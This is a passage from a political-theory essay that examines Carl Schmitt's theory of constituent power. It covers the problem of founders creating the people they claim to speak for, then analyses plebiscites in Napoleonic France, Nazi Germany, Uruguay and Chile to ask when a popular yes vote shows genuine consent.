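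Schmitt would say that the South African assembly was not exercising constituent power, because 34 principles already bound it. Negotiators had already made the fundamental decisions, and most South Africans had never had a chance to elect them. This description is accurate, but as an objection it is weaker than it seems, because the negotiators claimed only provisional authority and soon submitted to an election. A more serious difficulty is that Arato's procedure cannot begin unless the old rulers are willing to negotiate. The South African government was willing after years of unrest and sanctions.

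### Who authorized the procedure?

All of these critics rely on rules, and somebody had to make the first rules. Kelsen left the question of who made them to politics, because lawyers only needed to presuppose his basic norm.

*The complacency of legality* (2019) argues that this answer has made constitutional lawyers careless. They treat the constitution as given, and since 1945 European judges have removed one question after another from ordinary politics in its name. Populists can then ask who decided this, and citing the constitution will not satisfy them, because they are questioning the constitution itself. Some German jurists even hold that the people could not abandon the principles that parliament may not amend by adopting a new constitution under Article 146 of the Basic Law.

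The article compares Germany with Turkey, whose constitution also declares some provisions unamendable. It finds that Germany has a strong constitutional culture, while Turkey's 1982 constitution has arguably lacked legitimacy from the start. Declaring provisions unamendable protects the text but cannot make anyone believe in it. The article concludes that defenders of liberal constitutions must at some point stop citing the law and explain why it deserves support.

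Heller's *Theory of the State* appeared unfinished in 1934, a year after his death. He thought that Kelsen's theory had a norm without power and Schmitt's had power without a norm. A crowd can decide something only if its members follow some rule about what counts as their decision, so a people cannot decide anything before there are norms. Such a rule lasts only if influential groups consider it right. Heller noticed that Schmitt had conceded this by making a constitution's legitimacy depend on whether people recognize its maker's authority as well as his power (p. 136).

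Heller explains that a founding needs some shared sense of what is right. His account does not help where the main groups lack one, and he does not say who may speak for them.

Another answer is to look for a constitution's authority in what happens after its founding. In a later essay on constitutional democracy, Habermas described a constitution as a project that each generation can correct, so that those who were excluded at first can later make it their own. Stanton cites the political theorist John Dunn's similar point that citizens authorize a democratic government repeatedly, rather than in one mythical episode long ago.

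West Germany's Basic Law is a good test of this view. In 1949 a council of 65 delegates, chosen by the parliaments of the Länder, wrote it under Allied occupation, and there was no referendum. The Bavarian parliament voted against it but agreed to be bound by it if two-thirds of the Länder accepted. The preamble nevertheless appealed to the constituent power of the German people. If West Germans authorized this constitution at all, they did so afterwards, by voting and living under it.

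Schmitt had said much the same when he argued that people consent to a constitution by taking part in the public life it provides for (p. 139). The critics can answer that consent counts only where people can safely refuse it, which is why they insist on secret ballots and a legal opposition. West Germany mostly met this condition, and its citizens could vote out any government. But the Federal Constitutional Court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956, having found them to be enemies of the constitution, so citizens could no longer vote for either.

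## Does the people exist before someone acts in its name?

The drafters of the Basic Law wrote in its preamble that they had also acted for the Germans who could not take part, chiefly those under Soviet occupation. Founders often speak for people they have not consulted. Santambrogio (2024), in *Whose Constituent Power Is It?*, counts at least 53 constitutions that claim "the people" as their author. Schmitt needs this claim to be true at the founding. But in his account an unorganized people speaks mainly by answering someone, so it is hard to see how it could be a single actor before anybody spoke for it.

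### The circle

The difficulty can be set out in four steps:

1. A constitution is valid only if a people that already forms a political unity has decided on it (pp. 75–76).
2. A people forms such a unity only if it is conscious of being distinct and wants to exist politically (p. 127).
3. An unorganized people can show that it wants a particular constitution only when somebody calls on it and then reads its answer.
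4. So the unity that authorizes the founder seems to depend on the founder.

Schmitt never stated the third premise in this form. It combines his account of acclamation with his later remark that a people can only answer questions. The premise applies more to approval than to rejection, because a people can reject an old order without being asked, as the Germans did in November 1918.

The conclusion does not follow yet, because the third premise is about how a will becomes visible. A will might exist before anyone makes it visible, just as a patient can be ill before seeing a doctor. The first three steps establish only that outsiders cannot check what the founder says, so a founder who had invented the people's will would look much like one who had read it correctly. That is already awkward for Schmitt, who admits that the people's will is easily misread or falsified (p. 131).

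The stronger conclusion needs a further premise, that a common will does not exist until people know they share it. Schmitt comes close to this premise when he requires a people to be politically conscious. If a million people each privately want a republic and none of them knows about the others, they cannot yet act together. Somebody has to tell them, but clubs, newspapers and neighbours can do this over several decades instead of the founder. The circularity is therefore most serious where the founder is the first person to address these people as one body.

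### Schmitt on both sides

In Schmitt's account of constitution-making, the people's unity exists before the constitution. He says this unity does not arise while the constitution is being established (p. 75), and that it is a mistake to think a constitution must always found a new state (p. 76).

In his chapter on political form, Schmitt treats unity as something that people produce. Absolute monarchy, he writes, rests on the idea that the king's representation first produces the political unity (p. 239). That is his account of what monarchists believed, but he gives his own view in replying to his colleague Rudolf Smend, who had described the state as a process in which public opinion, elections and debates continually bind citizens together. Schmitt replies that every political unity has to be brought together, because it is "not by nature present" and rests on a human decision (p. 241).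 This does not fit the view he had endorsed in 1926, that unanimity is either natural or absent.

The passages on making constitutions and on political form are compatible if they describe different times. Somebody first forms a people, and later that people gives itself a constitution. Schmitt cannot allow one person to do both in a single act, because the constitution would then rest on that person's decision and be the people's in name only. Herrero reads him as coming close to allowing this. On her reading, the representative turns a crowd into a political unit and so makes it capable of giving itself a constitution.

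### France in 1789

France fits Schmitt's theory best because the two steps were far apart there. He says a people could act as a nation in 1789 only because the absolute monarchy had already made France one state (p. 127). The deputies who declared themselves the National Assembly did not create the nation they appealed to. Schmitt admits that their assembly was not formally a constitution-making one, because the king had convened it and voters had elected it by estates, with instructions (p. 128). But he thought holding this against them would be misplaced formalism, and he was sure the will of the French nation had prevailed (p. 134).

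The deputies were less sure whom they represented. In the debate that ended on 17 June, Jean-Joseph Mounier proposed calling them the representatives of the larger part of the nation, acting in the absence of the smaller part. This was accurate, since most of the nobles and clergy were sitting elsewhere. The majority preferred to claim that they represented the whole nation, and called themselves the "National Assembly".

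Many ordinary people in revolutionary France may also not have thought of themselves as part of a nation. In 1794 the Abbé Grégoire reported to the Convention that at least six million French people, out of some 28 million, knew no French. The historian Eugen Weber argued in *Peasants into Frenchmen* that many villagers came to feel French only after 1870, through schools, roads and military service. Schmitt required a people to have political consciousness, though not a common language.

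Other evidence supports him. In early 1790 young national guards from Brittany and Anjou met at Pontivy and declared that they were neither Bretons nor Angevins but French. They met on local initiative, though by then the Assembly had been speaking in the nation's name for more than six months. France in 1789 probably contained a politically conscious nation much smaller than the population the deputies spoke for.

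### Czechoslovakia in 1920

Schmitt cited the founding of Czechoslovakia, along with those of the American states, as an especially clear example of a constitution as a conscious decision (p. 76). But he later noted that Czech and Slovak party delegates passed its constitution on 29 February 1920 without a popular vote, and that almost 5 million inhabitants, most of them Germans, out of 13.6 million were not represented (pp. 134–135). He called the constitution "imposed", putting the word in quotation marks, and classed it among the exceptions and special cases in democratic practice. He did not say whether it was legitimate.

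No earlier state had formed a Czechoslovak people. Most Czechs had lived in the Austrian half of the Habsburg monarchy and most Slovaks in the Hungarian half. A committee of Czech politicians proclaimed the new state in Prague on 28 October 1918. The Czech parties then divided their seats in the assembly according to their 1911 election results, and a small circle of politicians picked the Slovak members.

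Deputies of the Germans of Bohemia and Moravia had meanwhile declared the German districts part of Austria, and Czech troops had occupied them. On 4 March 1919 German crowds gathered in a number of towns to demand self-determination, which was the way Schmitt considered natural for a people to express its will. Soldiers shot more than fifty people dead.

If "the people" meant everyone who lived in the country, more than a third of them took no part in the decision. If it meant only the Czechs and Slovaks, the founders had settled who belonged before anyone could vote on it. The founders had also partly created this narrower people. They wrote the preamble in the name of one "Czechoslovak nation" and listed strengthening its unity as an aim. The 1921 census then counted Czechs and Slovaks together as a nation of nearly nine million. Counted separately, the Czechs were only about half the population,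 and there were more Germans than Slovaks.

Schmitt could appeal to tacit consent, because German parties took part in the election of April 1920 and two of them joined the government in 1926. That was enough by his lenient standard (p. 139). But then the people who consented in April included Germans, who had not been part of the people that decided in February.

### Unity as a product of history

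One way to avoid the circularity is to generalize from France and say that a state forms a people over time, whatever its rulers intended. This keeps the claim that legitimacy comes from the people. Adults' promises are their own even though parents they did not choose shaped much of their character. Likewise, a nation that kings put together by war and marriage can make a decision that is its own and not the kings'.

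Common rule does not reliably produce a common will. The Habsburgs ruled the Czechs and Germans of Bohemia for almost four centuries, yet in 1918 the two groups wanted different states. So anyone who cites a long shared history still needs evidence that it produced a people.

*The Legitimacy of the People* makes a different objection, that the make-up of the people must be justified as much as the choice of a government. Many liberal and deliberative theorists leave it to history, on the grounds that a people cannot constitute itself. But hardly any democrat would accept "history made him king" as a reason to obey a king. Likewise, if history put a province inside a border, its inhabitants can reasonably ask why they must accept the majority there. Schmitt would say that existence needs no justification, but a king could defend his rule in the same way.

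### A shared enemy

Schmitt's work on the political offers another answer, since an attack can unite people whom no founder has yet addressed. Spain in 1808 is an example, and Schmitt later traced the modern partisan to its guerrilla war. Napoleon held the royal family in France and put his brother on the throne. Madrid rose on 2 May, and within weeks juntas formed in province after province. They did not agree on a central junta until September. Nobody had organized the resistance as a whole, although the juntas all claimed to act for their captive king, Ferdinand VII.

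Unity of this kind is real and easy to observe, but it is limited. Deputies at Cádiz wrote a constitution in 1812 that placed sovereignty in the nation. When Ferdinand returned two years later, he abolished it, and crowds cheered him. Spaniards had agreed that they did not want French rule, but this was no evidence that they wanted a constitution. The deputies had also defined the nation as the Spaniards of both hemispheres when juntas in Caracas and Buenos Aires were already breaking away.

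Somebody often has to say who the enemy is, too. An invading army is hard to mistake, but a minority at home or a foreign conspiracy becomes an enemy largely because a leader describes it as one. The argument is then circular again, because the leader creates the hostility that is meant to show that the people existed before him. A shared enemy therefore supports popular legitimacy only where people resisted before a leader told them to, and then mostly for the rejection itself.

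### Recognition afterwards

Hans Lindahl, a legal philosopher at Tilburg University, accepts that someone must speak first. *Inside and Outside Global Law* (Lindahl, 2019) adopts the philosopher Bernhard Waldenfels's observation that a group cannot itself say "we". Someone has to say it on the group's behalf, and in doing so claims both that the group exists and that some particular thing joins its members. So people are an "us", whom somebody addresses, before they are a "we". Lindahl writes that the first act "must come second if it is to be the first act", meaning that the speaker has to talk as if the group already existed and he were merely expressing its will.

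Whether the speaker was right depends on what happens next. Patberg (2019), in *Constituent Power and Struggles for Representation in a Global Context*, explains that for Lindahl constituent power succeeds only if the people addressed later come to see themselves as the source of the constitution, which they may refuse to do. Tushnet (2024), in *Constituent Power in Constitutional Theory, with a Note on Language and Method*, takes a related view from constitutional law. He thinks that lawyers need the concept to explain how irregular changes become binding, but that partisans misuse it by invoking it while making such changes.

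Lindahl thinks a founder can make a people only if the claim to act in its name has some basis in social reality and the people in question are at least capable of organization. These conditions are sensible but easy to meet, and the Germans of Bohemia would have met them.

Patberg objects that the theory offers no way to tell which claims deserve acceptance. A movement of poor farmers can claim to speak for a people that existing law ignores, but so can a far-right party. He prefers to rely on states, whose procedures can give everyone an equal say and filter out illegitimate projects. This requires an existing state, so it is little help with Czechoslovakia in 1918.

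Lindahl also holds that whoever takes the initiative always uses some force, because other ideas of the group lose out. Fossen (2019), in *Collective Action, Constituent Power, and Democracy*, thinks this overstates how much violence it takes to start acting together. The objection seems right for groups that people can decline to join, such as a chess club. But the Germans of Bohemia could not stay out of Czechoslovakia, so recognition by the inhabitants of a new state is weaker evidence than recognition by the members of a club.

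A refusal can also be hard to interpret. *The Paradox of Constituent Power* (2007) discusses the French and Dutch referendums on a constitutional treaty for the European Union, and argues that self-constitution is ambiguous because a collective self both constitutes and is constituted. Voters in both countries rejected the treaty in 2005, while Spanish and Luxembourg voters approved it. Some no voters may have denied that there was a European people, but others disliked the treaty or their own government. Officials counted the votes country by country, so the procedure presupposed that the French and the Dutch were peoples.

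This view preserves popular legitimacy only in part. A founding becomes legitimate if people accept it when they are free not to, but until then the founder relies on acceptance that has not yet been given. That is not enough for Schmitt, because for him the people's decision has to come first. Lindahl does not expect the difficulty to go away. In *Constituent Power in the Accusative* (2024), he rejects the philosopher Alessandro Ferrara's attempt to remove the paradox, arguing that it cannot account for what we owe to future generations. If those generations also belong to the people, no generation's acceptance is final.

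### Letting the founder make the people

The remaining possibility is to accept the circle and say that founders create peoples. Ferrara argues, much like Schmitt, that a constitution cannot establish itself and needs a sovereign actor with an intention of its own. Santambrogio answers that "the people" can only be a fictional actor. Rubinelli, quoted in *Towards an Institutionalist Vision of Constituent Power*, concludes that the idea of constituent power has served to create popular power rather than describe it.

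Constitutions can still have value if this is true. *Populist constitutionalism and constituent power* (2019) uses Taiwan and Ireland to argue that a constitutional system can come into being without any exercise of constituent power, and that constitutional law can then help to build a people capable of exercising it. Taiwan's constitution dates from 1946, when an assembly in Nanjing adopted it for the whole of China. From 1949 the government that had brought it to Taiwan controlled little other territory. Free elections to the whole parliament came only in the 1990s. In surveys by National Chengchi University, the share of residents who called themselves Taiwanese and not Chinese rose from about 18 per cent in 1992 to more than 60 per cent in 2020. On this view, when a preamble mentions the people, it refers to those whose interests the constitution has to serve, not to those who made it.

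That standard is defensible, but it bases legitimacy on the people's benefit rather than the people's decision. Duke, in *Can the people exercise constituent power?*, separates two claims that theorists often conflate. The first is that the people bears constituent power, which he reads narrowly as a claim about whom we should credit with major constitutional change. The second is that the people actually exercises that power. Someone who accepts the circle can keep the first claim as a convention about authorship, but Schmitt's theory needs both.

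*Constituent Power‐With* (2024) instead drops the idea of a single actor. In this account, each individual has constituent power and exercises it with others, mostly without noticing, through everyday obedience to the law. The people need not already be united, so the circularity disappears. But people in a dictatorship also obey the law, and their obedience helps keep the dictatorship going. The theory may therefore explain how a legal order exists but give no reason to call it the people's choice.

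Accepting the circle would create a serious problem for Schmitt. If founders may make the people whose will authorizes them, his theory gives no reason to object to the Bolsheviks and the Fascists, who, as he described them, meant first to create the conditions in which the people could truly express its will (p. 130).

### Evidence from before the founding

Whether a people existed before its founder is partly a question of fact. What people did together before the founder had any power over them is better evidence than the size of the crowd that cheers him, because he may have assembled the crowd. Poland had no state between 1795 and 1918, yet Poles rose against Russia in 1830 and again in 1863, under different leaders. But this people did not include all Polish speakers. When Polish nobles in Austrian Galicia planned a rising in 1846, Polish-speaking peasants killed about a thousand of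 them and their associates. Yet by 1920 a peasant politician from Galicia, Wincenty Witos, was prime minister in a war for Poland's survival.

When rivals agree on who the people are, that is also good evidence that the people existed before either side acted in its name. Scheidemann and Liebknecht wanted incompatible republics, but both addressed the Germans, an audience neither had invented. In Bohemia, the rival leaders disagreed about who the people were.

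Another test is whether a people can reject its founder's proposal and still exist. In May 1946 French voters rejected a draft constitution by about 53 to 47 per cent. Nobody concluded that there was no French people, and in October the same electorate approved a different draft. If the French had been a people only because the drafters called them one, there would have been no people to vote on the second draft after they rejected the first.

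People on the margins deserve the most attention, because founders seldom misjudge their own supporters. Two tests are whether those the founder counts as members also counted themselves as members, and whether they could safely have said otherwise. Statements made before the founder controlled the schools, the press or, today, the AI systems that citizens talk to are better evidence than later ones. By these tests, the Germans of 1918 were clearly a people before anyone proclaimed a republic, and so were the Czechs. The 13.6 million inhabitants of Czechoslovakia were not a single people, and it was still disputed whether Czechs and Slovaks were one when their politicians dissolved the state at the end of 1992 without a referendum.

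## Can acclamation be told from its imitation? Plebiscites from Napoleon to Hitler

A ruler can speak falsely for a people even when nobody doubts that the people exists. By 1800 the French had made a revolution and fought several wars as one nation. Napoleon, and later his nephew, repeatedly asked them to approve a new order by plebiscite, a yes-or-no popular vote on a question someone else has framed. Schmitt discussed these votes in *The Constitution-Making Power*, a chapter of his 1928 book. He admitted that the government had influenced them "rather strongly and ruthlessly", which made democrats suspicious of the plebiscite. In theory, though, he thought the method agreed completely with the democratic principle and with the people's constituent power (p. 134).

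He did not think pressure alone explained the results. The French wanted peace and order, and a no vote would have meant insecurity. Most citizens also prefer the answer that requires the least decision, and once the new order is in place, that answer is yes.

This is a good explanation, but it damages his theory. If the voters decided as little as they could, most of the decision came from the man who asked them.

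### The Bonapartes' votes

Napoleon seized power in November 1799. Article 95 of his new constitution promised a popular vote, but he put the constitution into force in December, before the voting had finished. A vote in 1802 made him consul for life. Another in 1804 made his imperial title hereditary, but voters could not say whether they wanted an emperor, because the Senate had already proclaimed one. His nephew Louis Napoleon, the elected president of the Second Republic, overthrew it on 2 December 1851 and became emperor a year later.

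The table gives the official results of the French plebiscites and of the two German votes that most resemble them. The yes share excludes invalid ballots. The early French turnouts are estimates.

| Vote | Subject | Yes | No votes | Turnout | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France 1800 | Napoleon's constitution | 99.9% | 1,562 | 46% | Open registers; constitution already in force |
| France 1802 | Consulship for life | 99.8% | about 8,400 | just over half | Open registers |
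| France 1804 | Hereditary empire | 99.9% | about 2,600 | under half | Open registers; emperor already proclaimed |
| France 1851 | Power to write a new constitution | 92% | about 650,000 | about 82% | Secret ballot for civilians; martial law in many areas, mass arrests |
| France 1852 | Restoration of the empire | 97% | about 253,000 | about 80% | Secret ballot; opposition press silenced |
| Germany, November 1933 | Leaving the League of Nations | 95.1% | 2.1 million | 96.3% | Secret ballot in law; no legal opposition |
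| Germany, August 1934 | Hitler as head of state | 89.9% | 4.3 million | 95.7% | The same; Hitler already in office |

The figures for 1800 are false. In 1972 the historian Claude Langlois reported finding only about 1.55 million yes votes in the surviving returns, not the 3,011,007 the government had announced. Wikipedia's *1800 French constitutional referendum* gives the same lower figure. Officials under Lucien Bonaparte, Napoleon's brother and minister of the interior, had added roughly 900,000 votes to the totals of the departments and credited the army and navy with about half a million more without a proper count. If the official estimate of the electorate is right, real turnout was less than a quarter.

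Napoleon would have won without the falsified votes, but with fewer than the roughly 1.8 million cast for the Jacobin constitution of 1793, which never took effect. As in the Russian vote of 2020, the falsification mainly made the electorate look more committed than it was.

The method of voting matters too. Up to 1804 a voter signed his name in a register for yes or for no, so the authorities had a record of anyone who voted no. The marquis de Lafayette voted no in 1802, explaining that he could not vote for such an office until public liberty had sufficient guarantees. About one voter in 430 did the same. Louis Napoleon also wanted open registers in 1851, but after protests he changed to a secret ballot for everyone except soldiers. About one voter in twelve voted no, although troops had just put down risings in the south and the police had arrested thousands of republicans. France had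 changed a great deal in half a century, so the secret ballot can't explain the whole increase, but such a large increase is still striking when voters were frightened.

A large yes vote was also a poor guide to the loyalty these rulers could expect. In May 1870 Napoleon III won another plebiscite by more than 7.3 million votes to about 1.5 million. Less than four months later the Prussians captured him at Sedan. Within two days a Paris crowd had helped proclaim a republic, and hardly anyone defended the empire.

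The word "plebiscite" still has a bad reputation. In Rome it meant what the common people ordered and established, as Bluche (2024) recalls from the jurist Gaius in *L'adhésion plébiscitaire*. Charles de Gaulle held several referendums between 1958 and 1969, and opponents campaigned against the "referendum-plebiscite". Bluche thinks that calling a referendum a disguised plebiscite remains the best way to discredit it.

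### Germany in November 1933

Hitler's government passed a law on popular votes on 14 July 1933. The law dropped the turnout requirement that had defeated the referendum of 1926, so a simple majority of valid votes was enough. It also let the government put any measure to a vote, not only statutes. Jung, in *Plebiszit und Diktatur*, classes the vote under this law as an instrument of government.

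Hitler's government first used a plebiscite to have voters approve Germany's departure from the League of Nations, which it had announced four weeks earlier. The ballot asked German men and women whether they approved this policy and were ready to declare it the expression of their own will. A voter who disliked both the League and Hitler could not say so on that ballot. The Reichstag election held the same day offered a single list. The Berlin writer Jochen Klepper noted in his diary that his household had supported the government on foreign policy and withheld its vote in the election.

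Omland (2001), in *Nationalsozialistische Volksabstimmungen und Reichstagswahlen in Kiel 1933-1938*, reconstructs how the vote worked in Kiel. Employers, schools and shops stopped work so that everyone could hear Hitler on the radio. Newspapers called non-voters saboteurs. People who had voted received a badge to wear, which exposed those who had not, and the party could check the lists of voters and visit anyone who was missing. The secret police ordered officers to use their guns more readily against people distributing Communist leaflets.

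The ballot remained secret in law, and the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, who was worried about foreign press coverage, forbade party offices to interfere. Secrecy could hold even in a concentration camp. At Glückstadt, 44 prisoners voted yes, 18 voted no and 8 cast invalid ballots, and the director complained that he could not find out the names of the "incorrigible" ones.

But voters did not know that. Victor Klemperer, a scholar of Jewish descent living in Dresden, wrote two days after the vote that he doubted anyone had broken the secrecy of the ballot. He thought it was enough that everybody believed someone had and was afraid.

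Sometimes their fear was justified. After the 1934 vote, a lawyer complained that officials in the village of Luhnstedt had marked ballots by creasing them. The district administrator rejected the complaint but named the lawyer and his political friends as the likely source of the village's 33 no votes. Richard Evans, a British historian of Nazi Germany, describes how stormtroopers marched people to the polls and how officials in some places removed the voting booths or put up signs saying that only traitors entered them.

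Historians disagree about how much officials falsified the count. Omland reports that Peter Hubert, who used the files of the court that reviewed elections, found little fraud in 1933 and 1934, while Jung suspects more, especially in 1934. Both rely on weak sources. People living under a dictatorship are unlikely to complain to its courts, and Jung draws largely on reports collected by the exiled Social Democrats, who had reasons to believe the worst. Omland found no proof of direct forgery in Kiel. The dispute matters less because even an honest count would be weak evidence of what frightened voters wanted.

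### Where people still voted no

In March 1933 about 58,000 people in Kiel voted for the Social Democrats or the Communists. Eight months later, in the plebiscite, only 13,207 voted no and 3,789 cast invalid ballots. In some polling districts the two parties had won 80 per cent of the vote in November 1932, and a year later the Nazi list won 80 per cent there. Some of these people had changed their minds, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them had.

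The remaining no votes came mostly from working-class areas. Omland first concluded that former Social Democrats had refused more often than former Communists, who were more isolated and in greater danger. He withdrew this in a 2010 preface because a better statistical model for the whole of Schleswig-Holstein had shown that the Communists refused more often. He also corrects Jung's view that large numbers of no votes were possible only in big cities. In Lohbrügge and a few other small places outside Hamburg, more than a fifth of voters refused.

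President Hindenburg died on 2 August 1934, and Hitler immediately took over his office under a law passed the day before. The vote on 19 August could only confirm this. Yet the number of no votes doubled. The official statistics for 35 districts, in *Die Wahlen zum Reichstag und die Volksabstimmung am 12. November 1933*, and *Die Volksabstimmung über das Staatsoberhaupt des Deutschen Reichs am 19. August 1934*, show where the increase came from:

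| District | No, November 1933 | No, August 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 13.0% | 20.4% |
| Berlin | 10.8% | 18.5% |
| Cologne-Aachen | 5.6% | 18.2% |
| Westphalia North | 5.6% | 15.8% |
| Koblenz-Trier | 2.1% | 12.5% |
| Lower Bavaria | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| East Prussia | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Palatinate | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| Whole country | 4.9% | 10.1% |

The big cities had the most no votes in both plebiscites, but the steepest rise was in the Catholic west. At the time of the 1933 vote, Hitler's treaty with the Vatican had just promised to protect Catholic organizations. By August 1934 the regime was harassing those organizations, and on 30 June it had Erich Klausener, a Catholic lay leader in Berlin, shot in the purge that also killed Ernst Röhm, the stormtroopers' commander. Religion cannot be the whole explanation, since the rise was smaller in Lower Bavaria, which was also Catholic.

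The question had also changed. Many Germans who disliked Hitler still wanted to leave the League of Nations, so voting no in 1933 had meant opposing a popular policy. The 1934 vote was about Hitler's own power. This gave conservatives who had trusted Hindenburg a new reason to hesitate, and Kiel's Nazi newspaper blamed them for the result.

The Palatinate shows why a low no vote is hard to interpret. In 1934 it had the highest turnout, over 98 per cent, and the smallest shares of no votes and invalid ballots. The exiled Social Democrats received reports of manipulation from some regions, including this one. The result may reflect unusual enthusiasm among voters or unusually thorough manipulation by officials.

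Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, called the result a failure in his diary, but the government would not admit it publicly. It had told newspapers not to print comparisons with November 1933, and people who questioned the figures risked prison. A special court in Kiel sentenced a bricklayer to four months for agreeing with a colleague who called the announced turnout a swindle. The regime held only one more plebiscite, in April 1938, on the annexation of Austria. The ballot had a large circle for yes and a small one for no, and officials announced 99 per cent in favour.

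### What a frightened yes can tell

The economist Timur Kuran calls this behaviour preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he explains that people misstate what they want when they would lose their jobs, friends or freedom by being honest. They weigh the relief of speaking honestly against the likely punishment, which seems smaller when many others speak out too. So a government can look secure until a few people dissent openly, and then lose its apparent support very quickly. In May 1989 East German officials announced that 98.85 per cent of voters had backed the official list in local elections, and six months later the Berlin Wall was open.

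A small calculation shows why a near-unanimous yes carries so little information. Let *s* be the share of voters who support the government and *d* the share of opponents who dare to vote no. If all supporters vote yes and nobody stays at home, then

no votes = *d* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose 70 per cent of voters support the government in one country and only 30 per cent do in another. If one opponent in twenty dares to vote no and the rest vote yes, the first country reports 98.5 per cent yes and the second 96.5 per cent. If nineteen in twenty dare, the figures are 71.5 and 33.5 per cent.

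A visitor who does not know which of the two countries he is in, and thinks both equally likely, learns that one randomly chosen voter voted yes. If opponents are afraid, this raises the probability that he is in the first country from 50 per cent to about 50.5 per cent. If they are not, it raises the probability to 68 per cent.

Knowing the whole result would help him only if he also knew how afraid people were, and he usually can't find that out. A no vote of 1.5 per cent could come from a country where 30 per cent oppose the government and one opponent in twenty dares to vote no, or from one where 75 per cent oppose it and one in fifty dares. Germany's no vote of 10.1 per cent in 1934 could mean that about a tenth of voters opposed Hitler, or about two-fifths if only one opponent in four took the risk.

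The no votes are therefore better evidence than the yes votes. Even if officials cheated in the government's favour, the no votes show the minimum size of the opposition, but the yes votes don't show a minimum level of support for the government. An increase in no votes is still hard to interpret, because the government may have had more opponents or the same opponents may have become braver.

The yes voters of 1933 were not necessarily all pretending, since a government can be both popular and feared. Omland has no doubt that most Germans approved of leaving the League. He thinks the yes voters included convinced Nazis, recent converts, opportunists and people who were afraid. Historians cannot work out the size of each group from the ballots, so they have to rely on diaries and secret reports.

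Such a vote can even leave people knowing less about each other. The exiled Social Democrats reported that many opponents of the regime became depressed after 12 November 1933, although they had expected a result close to 100 per cent. Those who had voted yes out of fear had made others like themselves feel alone. People assembled in a frightened crowd learn no more about each other, because each sees only what the others are willing to show.

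### Uruguay in 1980 and Chile in 1988

Dictators sometimes lose the votes they call. In November 1980 Uruguay's military government asked voters to approve a constitution that would have restored elections but placed the elected government under a security council controlled by the armed forces. Official propaganda linked a no vote to communism, and civilresistance.info's *Uruguay, Resisting Military Rule 1973-84* mentions arrests of people who campaigned for a no. According to Gonzalez's *Uruguay, 1980-1981*, most observers expected the government to win through an unfair campaign, fear or fraud. Instead, 57 per cent of the valid votes were against the constitution, on a turnout of 87 per cent, and the generals admitted defeat.

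The opposition's campaign was short and weak. In the last weeks the government tolerated some criticism and allowed politicians of the Colorado party, one of the two traditional parties, to publish a weekly against the draft. Most of the capital's newspapers and television stations supported the government. But the ballot papers were identical apart from the words "yes" and "no", and officials counted them honestly. Handelman, in *Politics and Plebiscites*, writes that the traditional parties almost unanimously opposed the draft, so voters knew that rejecting it was not a fringe opinion.

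Gonzalez thinks the generals' conduct needs explaining as much as the voters' does. Uruguay's officers ruled as a group, without a single leader, and disagreed about what should come next, so they could accept the electorate as an arbiter. They also saw themselves as defenders of the whole nation, which made it hard for them to falsify its vote. These were features of one officer corps, and no outsider could have relied on them beforehand.

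General Augusto Pinochet had held a vote on his own constitution in Chile two months before Uruguay's. There was no voter register, and the opposition had little chance to campaign. Officials announced 67 per cent in favour. The constitution required another vote eight years later on a candidate chosen by the military commanders, who nominated Pinochet. Pollack (2013) explains in *Chile's slow thaw* that Chileans could give him eight more years or have a new election. On 5 October 1988, 56 per cent voted no.

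The contest was unequal. Provincial governors and mayors whom Pinochet had appointed ran his local campaigns, according to Country Studies. A coalition of 16 parties campaigned for the no, and *Information on "Comando para el No", Chile* notes that its supporters were still being beaten and arrested. But each side received 15 minutes of free television a day. *1988 Chilean presidential referendum* says that these broadcasts went out late at night or early in the morning, and that only the government could also use prime time. Swissinfo adds that, unlike in 1980, there was a register of voters and the opposition could count the votes itself. NDI, an American organization that promotes democracy, helped a Chilean group prepare a quick count, which estimates the result from a sample of polling stations.

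The independent count mattered because Pinochet may not have meant to accept defeat. In documents published by the National Security Archive, an informant quotes him as saying he would not leave "no matter what". American intelligence also reported that his close supporters planned to provoke violence and derail the vote. On the night of the vote, when the opposition's figures were already circulating, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that the "no" side had won. The other commanders would not help Pinochet stay.

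Pinochet's official support thus fell from 67 per cent in the 1980 vote, which lacked these safeguards, to 44 per cent in the vote that had them. Some of that fall was surely real, because Chile had gone through a severe economic crisis in between and the question was different. Nobody can say how much, because the 1980 figure is too unreliable for comparison.

Both cases also qualify Schmitt's remark that people say yes because it requires the least decision. In Chile, a no vote led to an election under rules already in force. In Uruguay, it rejected the government's plan but left the government in place. Voters in neither country had to choose between the ruler and chaos, the choice Schmitt thought the French had faced. Louis Napoleon had himself created much of the danger that made a no vote alarming, by breaking the constitution before holding the plebiscite.

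### When a yes is worth something

A yes vote in a plebiscite is informative when voters had a real possibility of voting no. They must be able to refuse without punishment and believe that they can. They also need to have heard the case against the proposal and to know what will happen if it fails. Someone outside the government must be able to check the count.

These conditions need not hold perfectly, since the Uruguayan and Chilean governments dominated broadcasting and still lost. Once opponents can speak at all, voters who already agree learn that they are not alone, which may matter more than equal airtime. A secret ballot seems harder to do without, and the German votes show that a legal guarantee of secrecy is not enough if voters don't believe their ballots are secret.

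A very large majority can be genuine. In January 1935 the inhabitants of the Saar, a German-speaking territory under League of Nations administration, voted on its future. Foreign officials supervised the polls, foreign troops kept order, and the ballot was secret. Opponents of Hitler campaigned to keep the League's administration, though Nazi supporters harassed them. About 90 per cent voted to join Germany. Hitler's official share in the August 1934 plebiscite was almost the same, but the Saar vote is much better evidence of what people wanted, at least about which country to belong to.

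Schmitt would not require these conditions, since he thought no procedure could bind a people making a constitution (p. 131). He could say that anyone who sets conditions places a rule above the people.

But the conditions for believing a report of a decision are different from the conditions for making one. A people might reject its king in the street without a single ballot, and that would still count as a decision. When a ruler announces that the people has approved of him, others may still ask how he knows. Rules about evidence restrict the ruler's claim without restricting the people. Schmitt could have accepted such rules without giving up constituent power, but he would have had to admit that the official result of 1800 did not show what the French had decided.

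## Does the theory rule anything out? Schmitt's turn to National Socialism

In 1933 Schmitt had to judge such an announcement himself, when Hitler claimed that the German people had decided in his favor. Few jurists had written more than Schmitt about what it means for a people to decide, and a year earlier he had argued that a constitution need not let its enemies take power by legal means. If his theory could expose a false claim to speak for the people, he could have used it against Hitler's.

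### The equal chance

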